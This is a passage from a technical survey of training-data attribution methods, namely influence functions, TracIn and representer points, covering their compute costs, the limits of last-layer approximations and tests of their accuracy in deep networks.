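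For a batch of 32 sentence pairs, BERT-Base's average gradient takes 0.44 GB of memory, but storing a separate gradient for each pair takes 14 GB. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) reduces peak memory use by processing one layer at a time, so gradients for different layers don't have to be in memory together. The largest matrix in BERT-Base's transformer blocks has 768 × 3,072 weights, and 32 gradients for it take 0.3 GB. Attribution software can also work layer by layer, computing the dot product for one layer, adding it to the score and discarding the gradient.

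It can also find the dot product without building either gradient. Write a for the layer's inputs at one token and g for the loss derivatives at its outputs. The dot product of two examples' gradients is then

Σ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(gₜ · g′ₛ), summed over every token t in one example and every token s in the other.

For two texts of 128 tokens and the BERT matrix above, the formula takes about 63 million operations, while building both gradients and comparing them takes about 600 million. But each gradient only has to be built once, so building gradients in advance takes fewer operations when there are many comparisons. Comparing 64 training examples with 64 test examples takes about 260 billion operations with the formula and 48 billion with gradients built in advance.

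*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that estimates both counts for each layer and uses the route with the lower count. In tests on Pythia-410M with one test example, always building the gradients took 16% to 50% longer than this mixed approach for texts of 32 to 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, never building them took about 17% longer than the mixed approach.

### Storing gradients or recomputing them

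A developer who expects more questions can store the training gradients and compare each new test example with them. Recomputing the gradients for every new set of test examples takes almost no storage but repeats the pass over the training set, or k passes for TracIn.

For all of BERT-Base, recomputing the gradients is better than storing them, even if disk space is free. Reading the 190 TB of stored gradients at 5 GB per second takes more than ten hours. Recomputing them takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations if every sentence pair has 128 tokens, or about six minutes at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Real software would be slower, but probably not a hundred times slower. The last layer's gradients take up only 4 GB, which can be read in less than a second. Storing gradients therefore makes sense mainly when they are short, because they come from a small layer or the developer has compressed them.

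In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe an attribution library in which one command saves gradients to disk, usually in compressed form, and another goes through the training data and keeps only the scores for test examples chosen beforehand. They estimate that saving gradients during training makes the run about 17% slower. TracIn would then not need its extra passes, but only if the developer plans for attribution before training starts.

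The same trade-off arises for MAGIC, which calculates a training example's effect by differentiating through every step of a training run. For a run of N steps, the original version keeps about log N saved states at a time and needs computation proportional to N log N. Quirke and colleagues added a version that keeps about √N states and needs computation proportional to N. For 10,000 steps, their version keeps roughly 100 saved states instead of 13 but needs only about a thirteenth of the computation.

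### The 2018 timings

Yeh and colleagues (2018) timed how long representer points and influence functions took to score every training image for one test image. The table gives the average and standard deviation, in seconds, over 50 randomly chosen test images.

| Dataset | Influence functions, per test image | Representer points, refit (once) | Representer points, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
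| CIFAR-10 | 267.08 ± 248.20 | 7.09 ± 0.76 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| Animals with Attributes | 172.71 ± 32.63 | 12.41 ± 2.37 | 0.19 ± 0.12 |

At these rates, explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about a month with influence functions and about 17 minutes with representer points, including the refit. Yeh and colleagues concluded that representer points could provide explanations in real time.

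"Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks" measured a real speed gap between influence functions and representer points for the software it used, but most of that gap comes from computing s_test again for every test image. The paper computed influence functions from the last layer only on Animals with Attributes, and probably did the same on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier's last layer is usually small enough to invert its Hessian once and reuse the result, as Pruthi and colleagues did two years later. Each further test image then needs only a matrix-vector product and the comparisons with the training examples, which should take much less than 267 seconds. This is harder on Animals with Attributes, where the last-layer Hessian of a ResNet-50 with 50 classes takes up about 42 GB.

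The CIFAR-10 average is also imprecise, because the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average. Representer points exist only for the last layer, so the timings can't show how either method's running time grows when attribution covers the whole network.

### Measured costs on current language models

Liu and colleagues measured how fast several libraries could score training text for Qwen language models of different sizes. They used four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each and 512 training sequences of 512 tokens. They used one test example for most models and four for the two largest. The table shows how many training sequences their own library, which compressed the gradients, scored per second.

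| Model size (parameters) | Gradient dot product | EK-FAC influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 337 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 116 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The gradient dot product is TracIn with a single checkpoint, and EK-FAC approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. Adding EK-FAC's curvature estimate increased the time by only about a quarter at 110 billion parameters, because most of the work was running the model and computing gradients. At 6.9 sequences per second, these four GPUs would take about nine years to process a trillion tokens, and TracIn would need one such pass for each checkpoint. Splitting the work across thousands of GPUs would shorten the time but not reduce the total computation.

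Using curvature takes much longer without compression. With Kronfluence, a library that computes the curvature factors at full size, throughput on the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.4 sequences per second for dot products to 1 for EK-FAC. This test probably exaggerates the difference, because fitting the curvature involves some fixed work, which was spread over only 512 sequences.

Uncompressed curvature also takes far more memory. Processing one sequence at a time for a 7-billion-parameter model, Bergson needed 17 GB for dot products and about 440 GB across four GPUs for EK-FAC. With EK-FAC, it ran out of memory at 14 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model, using eight A100 GPUs, and gradient dot products on a 72-billion-parameter model. These limits depend on hardware and settings, and both papers compare the researchers' own library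 with its competitors.

These methods have largely eliminated the repeated search for s_test, which took up most of the time in the 2018 timings. EK-FAC fits an approximation of the curvature once and reuses it for every test example. On Pythia-410M with 1,024 training sequences, Liu and colleagues' uncompressed version took 223 seconds for one test example and 230 for 16. Bergson's version took 278 seconds for one and 461 for 16, so the time saved still depends on the software.

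Limited memory can make some of the repeated work necessary again. In another test, Liu and colleagues used a single B200 GPU to score 512 short training sequences for 64 test examples. Uncompressed EK-FAC took 17 seconds on GPT-2 small but 57 minutes on OLMo-3-7B, about 200 times as long for a model less than 60 times as large. All 64 test examples fit in memory together on GPT-2, but only four did on the larger model, so it probably needed 16 passes through the training data. Compression cut the time on OLMo-3-7B to about two minutes.

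Some methods follow the training run more closely than TracIn does, but they ran out of memory or disk space at smaller model sizes. On GPT-2, MAGIC and the uncompressed version of AdamW-influence each took about 20 minutes, and both ran out of GPU memory at 1.5 billion parameters. SOURCE took 14 minutes on GPT-2 and almost eight hours at 1.5 billion parameters. On OLMo-3-7B, it needed more than the 1 TB of disk space available.

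## How attribution came to rest on the last layer, and what that measures

Researchers wanted a shortcut because whole-network gradients take a lot of compute. The choice of the last layer in particular began with a network whose other layers were frozen, and later papers carried it over to networks trained end to end.

### From a frozen network to a convention

Koh and Liang wanted to show that two classifiers can give the same correct answer for different reasons. They trained a support vector machine that compared raw pixels and an Inception network, pretrained and frozen except for its last layer, both on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. For one test image of a fish, the support vector machine relied on training images with similar pixels, while Inception relied on the distinctive look of clownfish. Koh and Liang pointed out that training a network frozen in this way is the same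 as fitting logistic regression to its last hidden activations, so their influence scores covered every weight that the training had changed.

Representer points made the last layer part of the method's definition. Yeh and colleagues noted in 2018 that the theorem also applies to any hidden layer with ReLU activations, if that layer is treated as the output of a smaller network. The sum would then explain the hidden layer's activations instead of the prediction, which is usually less useful.

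TracIn works with any set of weights, and the abstract of the 2020 paper lists the choice of layers as one of three ways to make the method scale. For the CIFAR-10 comparison, Pruthi and colleagues computed influence functions from the last layer only, and said that this mimicked Koh and Liang's Inception experiment. But Koh and Liang had frozen Inception's earlier layers, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had trained all 56 layers of their network and only assumed the earlier ones were frozen when they computed the scores.

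They give less explanation elsewhere. For the encyclopedia classifier, trained on 560,000 entries in 14 classes, they mention in half a sentence that the gradients come from the last layer, but don't say why. They also say which layer they used for ImageNet, but not for the house-price model. For the small MNIST network, they say they used all the parameters.

A comparison on language models then seemed to show that the last-layer shortcut was harmless. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and on sentence pairs from MNLI. LiSSA became less stable with every layer they added, so they compared influence functions computed on the top five layers with those computed on the last layer alone. Over 100 test examples and 500 training examples, both ranked the training examples in much the same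 order. Scoring one test example took about five minutes with five layers and less than 0.01 seconds with one.

From then on, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only the last-layer versions. They say so in one sentence, but their results tables label the method "IF", so a reader who goes straight to the tables could easily miss the restriction. The agreement between the two versions is also limited evidence, because both ignore more than half of BERT's layers, and two approximations can agree with each other without matching the effects of retraining. The paper's retraining test covered only the last-layer versions.

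In 2023, Park and colleagues used influence functions as a baseline for TRAK, computing them only for the last linear layer. They did this partly because the original work had, and partly because adding layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, still describe restricting the calculation to certain layers as a common workaround for language models, and they see little consensus on which layers to choose.

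### Error times activation

To see what a last-layer score contains, let h again be an example's last hidden activations, W the last layer's weights and g the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, g is the output error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus a vector that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The last layer's gradient is ghᵀ, as in the derivation of representer points, so its entry for class j and activation k is gⱼhₖ. For a second example with activations h′ and error g′, the dot product of the two gradients is

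Σ gⱼhₖg′ⱼh′ₖ = (g · g′)(h · h′), summed over all classes j and activations k.

The score is the similarity of the errors multiplied by the similarity of the activations. If the layer has a bias (a constant added to each logit), including its gradient adds 1 to the activation similarity.

Suppose a training example and a test example both belong to the first class of a two-class network. The training example has activations (1, 2), and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.6. The test example has activations (2, 1), and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9. The errors are (−0.4, 0.4) and (−0.1, 0.1). The activation similarity is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the error similarity is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the score is 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. The dot product of the full gradients, (−0.4, −0.8, 0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1), is also 0.32.

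On the last layer, all three founding methods compute a version of this product. In the table, g and h belong to the training example, and g′ and h′ to the test example.

| Method | Score from the last layer |
|---|---|
| TracIn | η(g · g′)(h · h′), summed over checkpoints |
| Representer points, for the logit of class j | −gⱼ(h · h′)/(2λn) |
| Influence functions, for a model with one logit | gg′(hᵀH⁻¹h′)/n |

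Representer points leave out the test example's error because they explain a logit rather than a loss. Influence functions keep both errors but compare the activations through the inverse Hessian, which gives more weight to directions in which the training activations vary little. With several classes, the Hessian couples the errors and activations, so the score is no longer a single product, though it still depends on each example only through g and h.

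Yeh and colleagues (2022) wrote all three methods as a similarity multiplied by loss terms. Representer points always take the similarity from the last layer, but influence functions and TracIn can use any choice of weights. Restricting these two to the last layer changes the similarity but not the loss terms. When the whole network is used, two examples are similar if a change to the weights that affects one output also affects the other. When only the last layer is used, they are similar if their last hidden activations point in similar directions.

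### Signs and rankings

In many networks, such as ResNets, the last layer's inputs have passed through a ReLU, so h · h′ can't be negative. With two classes, the sign of a TracIn score then depends only on the labels. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p, the error is (1 − p) times either (−1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the label. The error similarity is therefore 2(1 − p)(1 − p′) when the labels agree and the negative of that when they differ. Every training example with the test example's label is a proponent, and every other one is an opponent. Adding checkpoints doesn't change this, because each checkpoint contributes a term with the same sign.

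With more than two classes, an example with a different label can be a proponent. If the network mistakes both a cat and a dog for a deer, training on the cat makes "deer" less likely for the dog too. But an example with the same label still can't be an opponent, because every term in their error similarity is positive or zero. Last-layer TracIn therefore could not find a harmful image like the one in Koh and Liang's digit classifier, where one 7 made another 7 harder to recognise.

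Influence functions can identify training images from another class that helped a prediction, because the inverse Hessian can change the sign of an image's influence. In the Inception experiment, some of the training images that helped most with the test fish were dogs. Inception's last hidden activations are never negative, so a plain dot product would have counted every dog against the fish. In BERT and GPT-2, these activations can be negative, so the labels don't determine the sign even with a plain dot product.

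A large error can also push an example to the top of many rankings. In the worked example, the test example's score with itself is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, less than a third of its 0.32 score with the training example. If the test example were also in the training set, last-layer gradients would rank it below the other training example as an explanation of its own prediction, simply because the model fits the other example less well.

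Pezeshkpour and colleagues found this pattern throughout their film reviews. They used each training review as a test example and checked whether each method ranked that same review first. Influence functions, gradient dot products and representer points did so about 0.01% of the time. Cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores their length, did so 96% of the time, and the distance between activations did so every time. They attribute the low scores to a few training examples with very large gradients, which ranked highest whatever the test example was.

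This means that the top of the list gives little information about the particular test example. This isn't a test of accuracy, since a review that the model fits well may have little effect even on its own prediction. The list gives so little information because, in the formula for two classes and one checkpoint, the test example's error multiplies every score by the same amount, so only its label and activations can affect the ranking.

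### What happens in the earlier layers

Two training examples with the same activations and errors get the same last-layer score for any given test example, even if their inputs are very different and training on them changed the earlier layers in different ways.

A network with two inputs and three weights is enough to show the problem. Its hidden activation is h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, its prediction is vh, and all three weights are 1. The loss is half the squared error. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the test input is (1, 0), and every label is 2. For all three inputs, the activation is 1, the prediction is 1 and the error is −1. The last column of the table shows how the test loss changes after one step on each training example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and all the weights trainable.

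| Training input | Dot product, last layer | Dot product, whole network | Drop in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.188 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.095 |

Both steps raise v by the same amount, and the last-layer score measures only that change. The first step also raises u₁, which the test prediction depends on, while the second raises u₂, which has no effect on that prediction. The first example therefore helps about twice as much, as the dot product for the whole network correctly predicts.

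Feldman and Zhang measured how much this can matter in a real network. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), they looked for images that a ResNet-50 memorises from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, and counted an image as memorised if networks trained on it labelled it correctly at least 25 percentage points more often than networks trained without it.

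They then tried a faster version. They trained one ResNet-50 on all the images, stored its last hidden activations, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets of those activations. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but the results were completely different.

| | Whole network retrained | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training images | 18,099 | 38 |
| Test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |

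The difference arises partly because the omitted images had already shaped the activations, so leaving them out when training the last layer hardly mattered. Each new last layer was trained without 30% of the images, yet its accuracy was almost exactly that of the network trained on every image, which reached 75.9%. The last-layer version did find 457 pairs in which a training image noticeably affected a test image, but in most of them the two images didn't look alike, whereas they did in most of the pairs that Feldman and Zhang found by retraining whole networks.

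This experiment compares two kinds of retraining and uses no gradient approximation, so it shows a limit that better calculation cannot overcome. Influence functions restricted to the last layer estimate the effect of retraining that layer, and even a perfect estimate would miss nearly all the memorisation that Feldman and Zhang found.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found no single layer, including the last, that stood out as receiving more influence from memorised examples than from typical ones. The paper was testing a belief held by many researchers, that networks do most of their memorising in the last few layers. Someone might use that belief to defend the shortcut.

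### When the restriction is justified

These objections don't apply to last-layer scores when the model's other layers stayed fixed during training. Developers often freeze a large pretrained network and train a new last layer for their own task. Restricting the scores to that layer then loses nothing. Including the frozen layers would make the scores less accurate, because their gradients describe changes that training never made.

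The mathematics of influence functions also works better on the last layer. With the activations fixed, cross-entropy is a convex function of that layer's weights, and a penalty on squared weights ensures a single optimum. Koh and Liang derived influence functions under these conditions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions accurately capture the effect of removing an example from logistic regression with such a penalty. In the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues tested four ways of computing influence functions on logistic regression, and three predicted leave-one-out effects much better than random.

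Koh and Liang's attack on the frozen Inception network shows how useful the scores can be in this setting. For each of 591 correctly classified test images, they used influence functions to choose a tiny change to one of the 1,800 training images, and retrained the last layer after each adjustment. Changing one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of the test images, changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. A person could not see the changes, but they moved the images' last hidden activations about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class.

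Finding these changes required differentiating through the whole network, because each pixel affects the last layer only through the frozen layers before it. The attack is good evidence that last-layer influence functions predict the effect of retraining the last layer. It doesn't show that the same changes would have worked if Koh and Liang had retrained every layer.

Even when the earlier layers are frozen, the scores cover only the data used to train the last layer. Koh and Liang took their dog and fish images from ImageNet, on which Inception had already been trained. Many of those images had probably helped train the frozen layers, and the scores leave out that earlier contribution.

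When all of a network's layers have been trained, the best argument for using only the last layer is that including more layers may give worse results. A developer can often invert the last layer's Hessian exactly, while a calculation over more layers may fail to converge. The last-layer result is precise but answers a narrower question than the intended one, so whether it is better than an unreliable calculation over more layers depends on how well it predicts the results of retraining.

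### Last layer or all layers: tests against retraining

Few papers compare last-layer and all-layer scores with everything else equal. Tsai and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 in the deletion experiments described earlier, in which they removed opponents and retrained small convolutional networks. One version of the score compared last hidden activations, and the other the derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter. Both used the α tracked over all of training, so only the similarity differed. The table gives the average rise in the test example's prediction score, with 95% confidence intervals.

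| Dataset | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.44 ± 0.46 | 3.52 ± 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.26 ± 0.13 | 3.26 ± 0.19 |
| Toxicity | 1.34 ± 0.22 | 2.08 ± 0.23 |
| AG News | 2.14 ± 0.27 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |

Using all layers clearly helped on CIFAR-10 and on the toxic comments, where the score rose by about 50%. The difference was smaller on AG News, and there was almost none on MNIST. The last layer evidently captures much of the effect in these networks, but they have only three convolutional layers and separate only two classes, so these results don't show how much it would capture in a deep network.

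The same experiments suggest that a more precise calculation doesn't make up for using only the last layer. On the two text datasets, Tsai and colleagues also used the last layer's inverse Hessian to compare activations. This lowered the score from 1.34 to 0.42 on toxic comments and from 2.14 to 0.92 on AG News. The inverse Hessian should improve predictions of the effect of retraining only the last layer, but here it worsened predictions of the effect of retraining the full model. A different amount of damping might have changed the result.

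The gap was wider in Yeh and colleagues' 2022 experiments with TracIn on a small AG News classifier. Removing opponents should raise the test example's score. The score rose by 0.046 when the opponents were chosen using all layers, but fell by 0.032 when they were chosen using the last layer.

Last-layer scores are still far better than chance. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 500 film reviews with the highest last-layer influence, out of 6,920, and retrained BERT. The probability of the originally predicted class fell by 0.53 on average, compared with 0.02 when they removed reviews at random. But removing the reviews with the closest activations lowered it by 0.54, so on this task the errors and the Hessian added nothing to a nearest-neighbour search. They did help on MNLI, where removing the examples selected by influence functions lowered the probability by 0.41, compared with 0.31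 for the best of three activation similarities. Part of the advantage over random removal may come from deleting many examples of one class.

### Generative language models

Using only the last layer saves much less in a small language model than in a classifier. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix holds about 38.6 million weights, nearly a third of the model.

GPT-2 also uses this matrix at the other end of the network, to turn each input token into a list of 768 numbers called its embedding. The last layer is therefore also the first. Let xₜ be the token at position t, dₜ the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's embedding, and e(xₜ) a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the shared matrix is then

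Σ gₜhₜᵀ + Σ e(xₜ)dₜᵀ, summed over the positions t in the text.

The first sum is the usual product of errors and activations. The second comes from the input side, and computing it requires passing derivatives back through every layer. Standard software adds the two sums, so a score computed from the "last layer" of GPT-2 may also include a comparison of the first layer. A developer who wants only the output side has to treat the input and output uses as separate matrices.

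A paper that excludes the input or output layer of such a model can be ambiguous for the same reason. Bae and colleagues, for example, excluded embedding layers from their influence functions in 2024. If the embedding and output layers share a matrix, readers also need to know whether the exclusion covers the output layer.

Sharing the matrix also removes the main theoretical argument for the shortcut. Changing the output weights changes the embeddings too, so the activations that reach the last layer are no longer fixed and the problem is no longer convex. The representer theorem fails in its original form because the condition for a zero gradient now includes the second sum. Separating the two uses of the matrix and freezing the input side restores both convexity and the theorem, but only for a model that differs from the one the developer trained.

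The error similarity also behaves differently when there are tens of thousands of possible answers. A language model makes a prediction at every position in a text, and a last-layer score adds up the products for every pair of positions, one from each text. Suppose the next token is the same at both positions and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 each time. That token alone contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to the error similarity. If the next tokens differ, and the model gives each a probability of 0.3 at its own position and 0.01 at the other, the two tokens together contribute only −0.014.

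A last-layer score depends mainly on places where the training text and the test text continue with the same token after similar contexts. A training text that states the same fact in another language may have few such matches and get a low score, even if it helped the earlier layers learn the fact. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues, who had studied classifiers, noted that their findings about the last layer might not hold for tasks with generative output.

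The output matrix makes up a smaller fraction of larger models, and many developers no longer share it with the input. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model has a separate output matrix of about 131 million weights. Restricting attribution to that matrix leaves out more than 98% of the model's parameters, yet the Hessian for those weights would still take up about 69 PB.

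## Accuracy in deep networks: doubts since 2020 and the replies

Influence scores for deep networks can be wrong even when they are computed with every layer and the exact inverse Hessian. The formula assumes a convex loss and training that has converged, and deep networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang had compared their estimates with retraining on only one tiny neural network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) made the same comparison on a series of networks up to ResNet-50 and found that the estimates were often inaccurate.

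### The fragility experiments

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Networks for this task are small enough that the Hessian can be inverted exactly, which rules out LiSSA as a source of error. They trained each network for 60,000 steps and picked the test flower with the highest loss. They then removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time, continuing training from the existing weights for 7,500 steps after each removal.

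For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening the network to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Estimates made with LiSSA were only slightly worse than those made with the exact Hessian, so the solver wasn't the main source of error. Basu and colleagues suspected that curvature was, because the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grew with depth, and a straight-line approximation fails sooner on a sharply curved loss. In one test, stronger weight decay reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

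They also tested Koh and Liang's convolutional network. With weight decay, the estimates were again good for the 100 most influential training images, but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of influence. Accuracy also varied with the test image, with Spearman correlations from 0.38 to 0.92.

For each larger network, they used two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, roughly in order of depth.

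| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The downward trend is clear, but each figure comes from a single test image and 40 removals, so small differences between rows mean little. Weight decay did not always help. Training without it lowered the small CNN's correlation on MNIST from 0.87 to 0.35, but raised ResNet-18's on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69 for the test image with the highest loss.

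The last experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random, removed each one's 50 most influential training images one at a time, and continued training for two epochs after each removal. The correlations were all below 0.15. But two more epochs of training with nothing removed lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. Deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million probably has a far smaller effect, so the low correlations may be due to poor measurement as much as to poor scores.

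### Was the test at fault?

Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests on the effects of depth and width. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, therefore repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of either.

This refutation is weaker than it looks, because they computed influence from the last layer only and retrained only that layer after each removal. With the earlier layers frozen, the loss is convex at any depth, so depth had little chance to affect the results. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the correlation fell sharply as networks grew. The only significant correlation came from a small fully connected network on MNIST.

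Their criticisms of the measurements are more persuasive. When they continued training after removing an example, the test loss settled smoothly for an Iris network but fluctuated for an MNIST network. The MNIST network had probably left the minimum around which the influence formula approximates the loss, so the result was no longer a fair check of the formula. They also point out that removing an example changes its weight by only 1/n, about 0.007 for Iris and 0.00002 for MNIST. The effect to be detected therefore shrinks as the dataset grows.

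Epifano and colleagues also object to the Spearman correlation. It was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, but the estimated and measured changes matched well, apart from scale, in only one. That is a good reason to report errors in size as well, though a correlation of 0.85 is still useful to someone who only wants a ranking.

### Why one example's effect is hard to measure

Two networks trained on the same data can differ because they started from different random weights or saw the examples in a different order. K and Søgaard varied the initial weights, the data order and the batch size one at a time, and compared the resulting scores over 200 test examples. Every method they tested was extremely sensitive to the initial weights, and leave-one-out retraining, the supposed ground truth, was among the most sensitive. If the effect of removing an example changes with the random seed,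 even a perfect estimate for one network will look wrong when checked against another.

Self-influence seems more stable. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) trained pairs of translation and question-answering models that differed in initial weights, data order and batch size at once. The self-influence rankings from each pair agreed much better than the influence scores in K and Søgaard's tests, where the Spearman correlation was below 0.07. This stability may be one reason influence functions can find wrong labels in networks where they fail leave-one-out tests.

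One remedy is to train many networks with the example and many without it, and compare the average losses. K and Søgaard call the difference the expected leave-one-out effect. However, averaging reduces noise slowly. Suppose the loss on a test example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing a training example raises it by 0.001. Measuring this effect with a standard error of half its size would require 20,000 networks trained with the example and 20,000 without it.

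Bae and colleagues ran into this problem when they evaluated SOURCE. Every method's LDS was much lower when the subsets left out only one training example than when they left out more.

Removing an example might leave the mean loss across training runs unchanged but make a rare bad outcome more common. To detect this, an experimenter has to compare the whole distribution of losses, which takes even more runs. Under a distributional definition of attribution, a score describes the training procedure rather than the particular network that a developer has deployed.

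### Removing groups

Basu and colleagues suggested removing many examples at once for ImageNet, which produces a larger effect that is easier to measure. But the sum of the scores for single examples can be far from the actual effect of removing the group, even if each score is exact.

For example, the one-weight model with its original penalty has its optimum at w = 0.5. If we remove both (1, 1) and (2, 2), only (1, −1) remains and the optimum falls to −0.333.

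| Calculation | Change in w |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two influence estimates | −0.313 |
| Sum of the two exact single removals | −0.571 |
| Influence estimate with a second-order correction | −0.508 |
| Exact removal of both points | −0.833 |

Either point can hold the weight up without the other, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

To derive the correction, let g be the sum of the removed examples' gradients divided by n, and let C be the part of the Hessian H that comes from those examples. For a quadratic loss, removing the group shifts the parameters by

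(H − C)⁻¹g = H⁻¹g + H⁻¹CH⁻¹g + …

The first term is the sum of the ordinary influence estimates. The second multiplies each removed example's curvature by every removed example's gradient, so it includes an interaction for each pair in the group. In the one-weight model, C is 5/8 of H, so the correction multiplies −0.313 by 1 + 5/8. Basu, You and Feizi added a second-order correction of this kind in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2020). Epifano and colleagues call the results promising but note that the extra term takes more computation and that choosing a good group is itself difficult.

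The correction also can't help much if the first-order estimate is poor. In preliminary tests of ordinary influence functions, Basu and colleagues found that group estimates were fairly accurate for small groups on Iris. For ResNet-18, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size.

### Five reasons for the mismatch

By 2022, researchers knew that influence functions often disagreed with retraining, but not which approximation was responsible. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues changed retraining into the influence formula one step at a time and measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved at each step.

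The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch without one example and retraining without it from the already trained parameters. A convex loss with a single optimum has no such gap, but a large network has many optima, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. Basu and colleagues had compared the two kinds of retraining and found similar results, so they considered it safe to start from the trained parameters.

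The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the parameters near their trained values in a way that ordinary retraining doesn't.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped before the loss reached a minimum. Continuing without one example then also trains the network further on all the others, so comparing the weights before and after can mislead. For example, suppose that training of the one-weight model without its penalty stopped at w = 0.3. Removing (1, 1) and continuing to convergence raises w to 0.6, although (1, 1) had been pulling w upwards. Continuing with all three points would have raised it to 0.667, so the removal itself lowers w by 0.067. The influence formula, applied at w = 0.3, predicts a fall of 0.117, which is in the right direction, unlike the rise in the before-and-after comparison.

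The last two components are errors in the calculation. Linearisation error comes from treating the parameters' response to the removal as linear. Solver error comes from LiSSA's approximation of the inverse Hessian.

The table shows the size of each component, measured as the average distance between the outputs before and after the step. Each figure is an average over 20 randomly chosen training examples. The transformer is a two-layer language model trained on news text.

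| Component | Logistic regression, cancer data | ResNet-20, MNIST | Transformer, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 0.000 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity | 0.000 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence | 0.000 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
| Linearisation | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
| Solver | 0.000 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

Nearly all of the mismatch in the ResNet comes from the first three components. The calculation errors are larger in the transformer, but still much smaller than the other gaps. A better solver would therefore bring influence functions only slightly closer to the results of retraining.

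The same method tests some of the explanations from 2020. In a fully connected network on MNIST, weight decay reduced every component, in line with most of Basu and colleagues' results. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect on any component. More damping reduced the calculation errors but widened the proximity gap, so a developer who raises λ to make LiSSA converge moves the scores further from the effect of retraining. Removing a larger share of the training data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap, so the effect of removing a large group is harder to predict, even though it is easier to measure.

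### The proximal Bregman response function

If the first three components are differences between questions and not errors, influence functions must be answering some other question well. Bae, Ng and colleagues define it as follows. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not training converged. To remove example z, find the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n)L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

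The second term cancels z's share of the training loss, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the trained network. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. If y is the network's output for training example i under θ, yˢ is its output under θˢ, and ℓᵢ is the loss as a function of the output, then

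Dᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ) · (y − yˢ).

For half the squared error, this is ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the label. For cross-entropy, it has the same effect as replacing the labels with the trained network's own probabilities. Without the second term, θˢ is the best solution, so the result does not include the effects of further training. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the best parameters as the weight removed from z varies from zero to 1/n.

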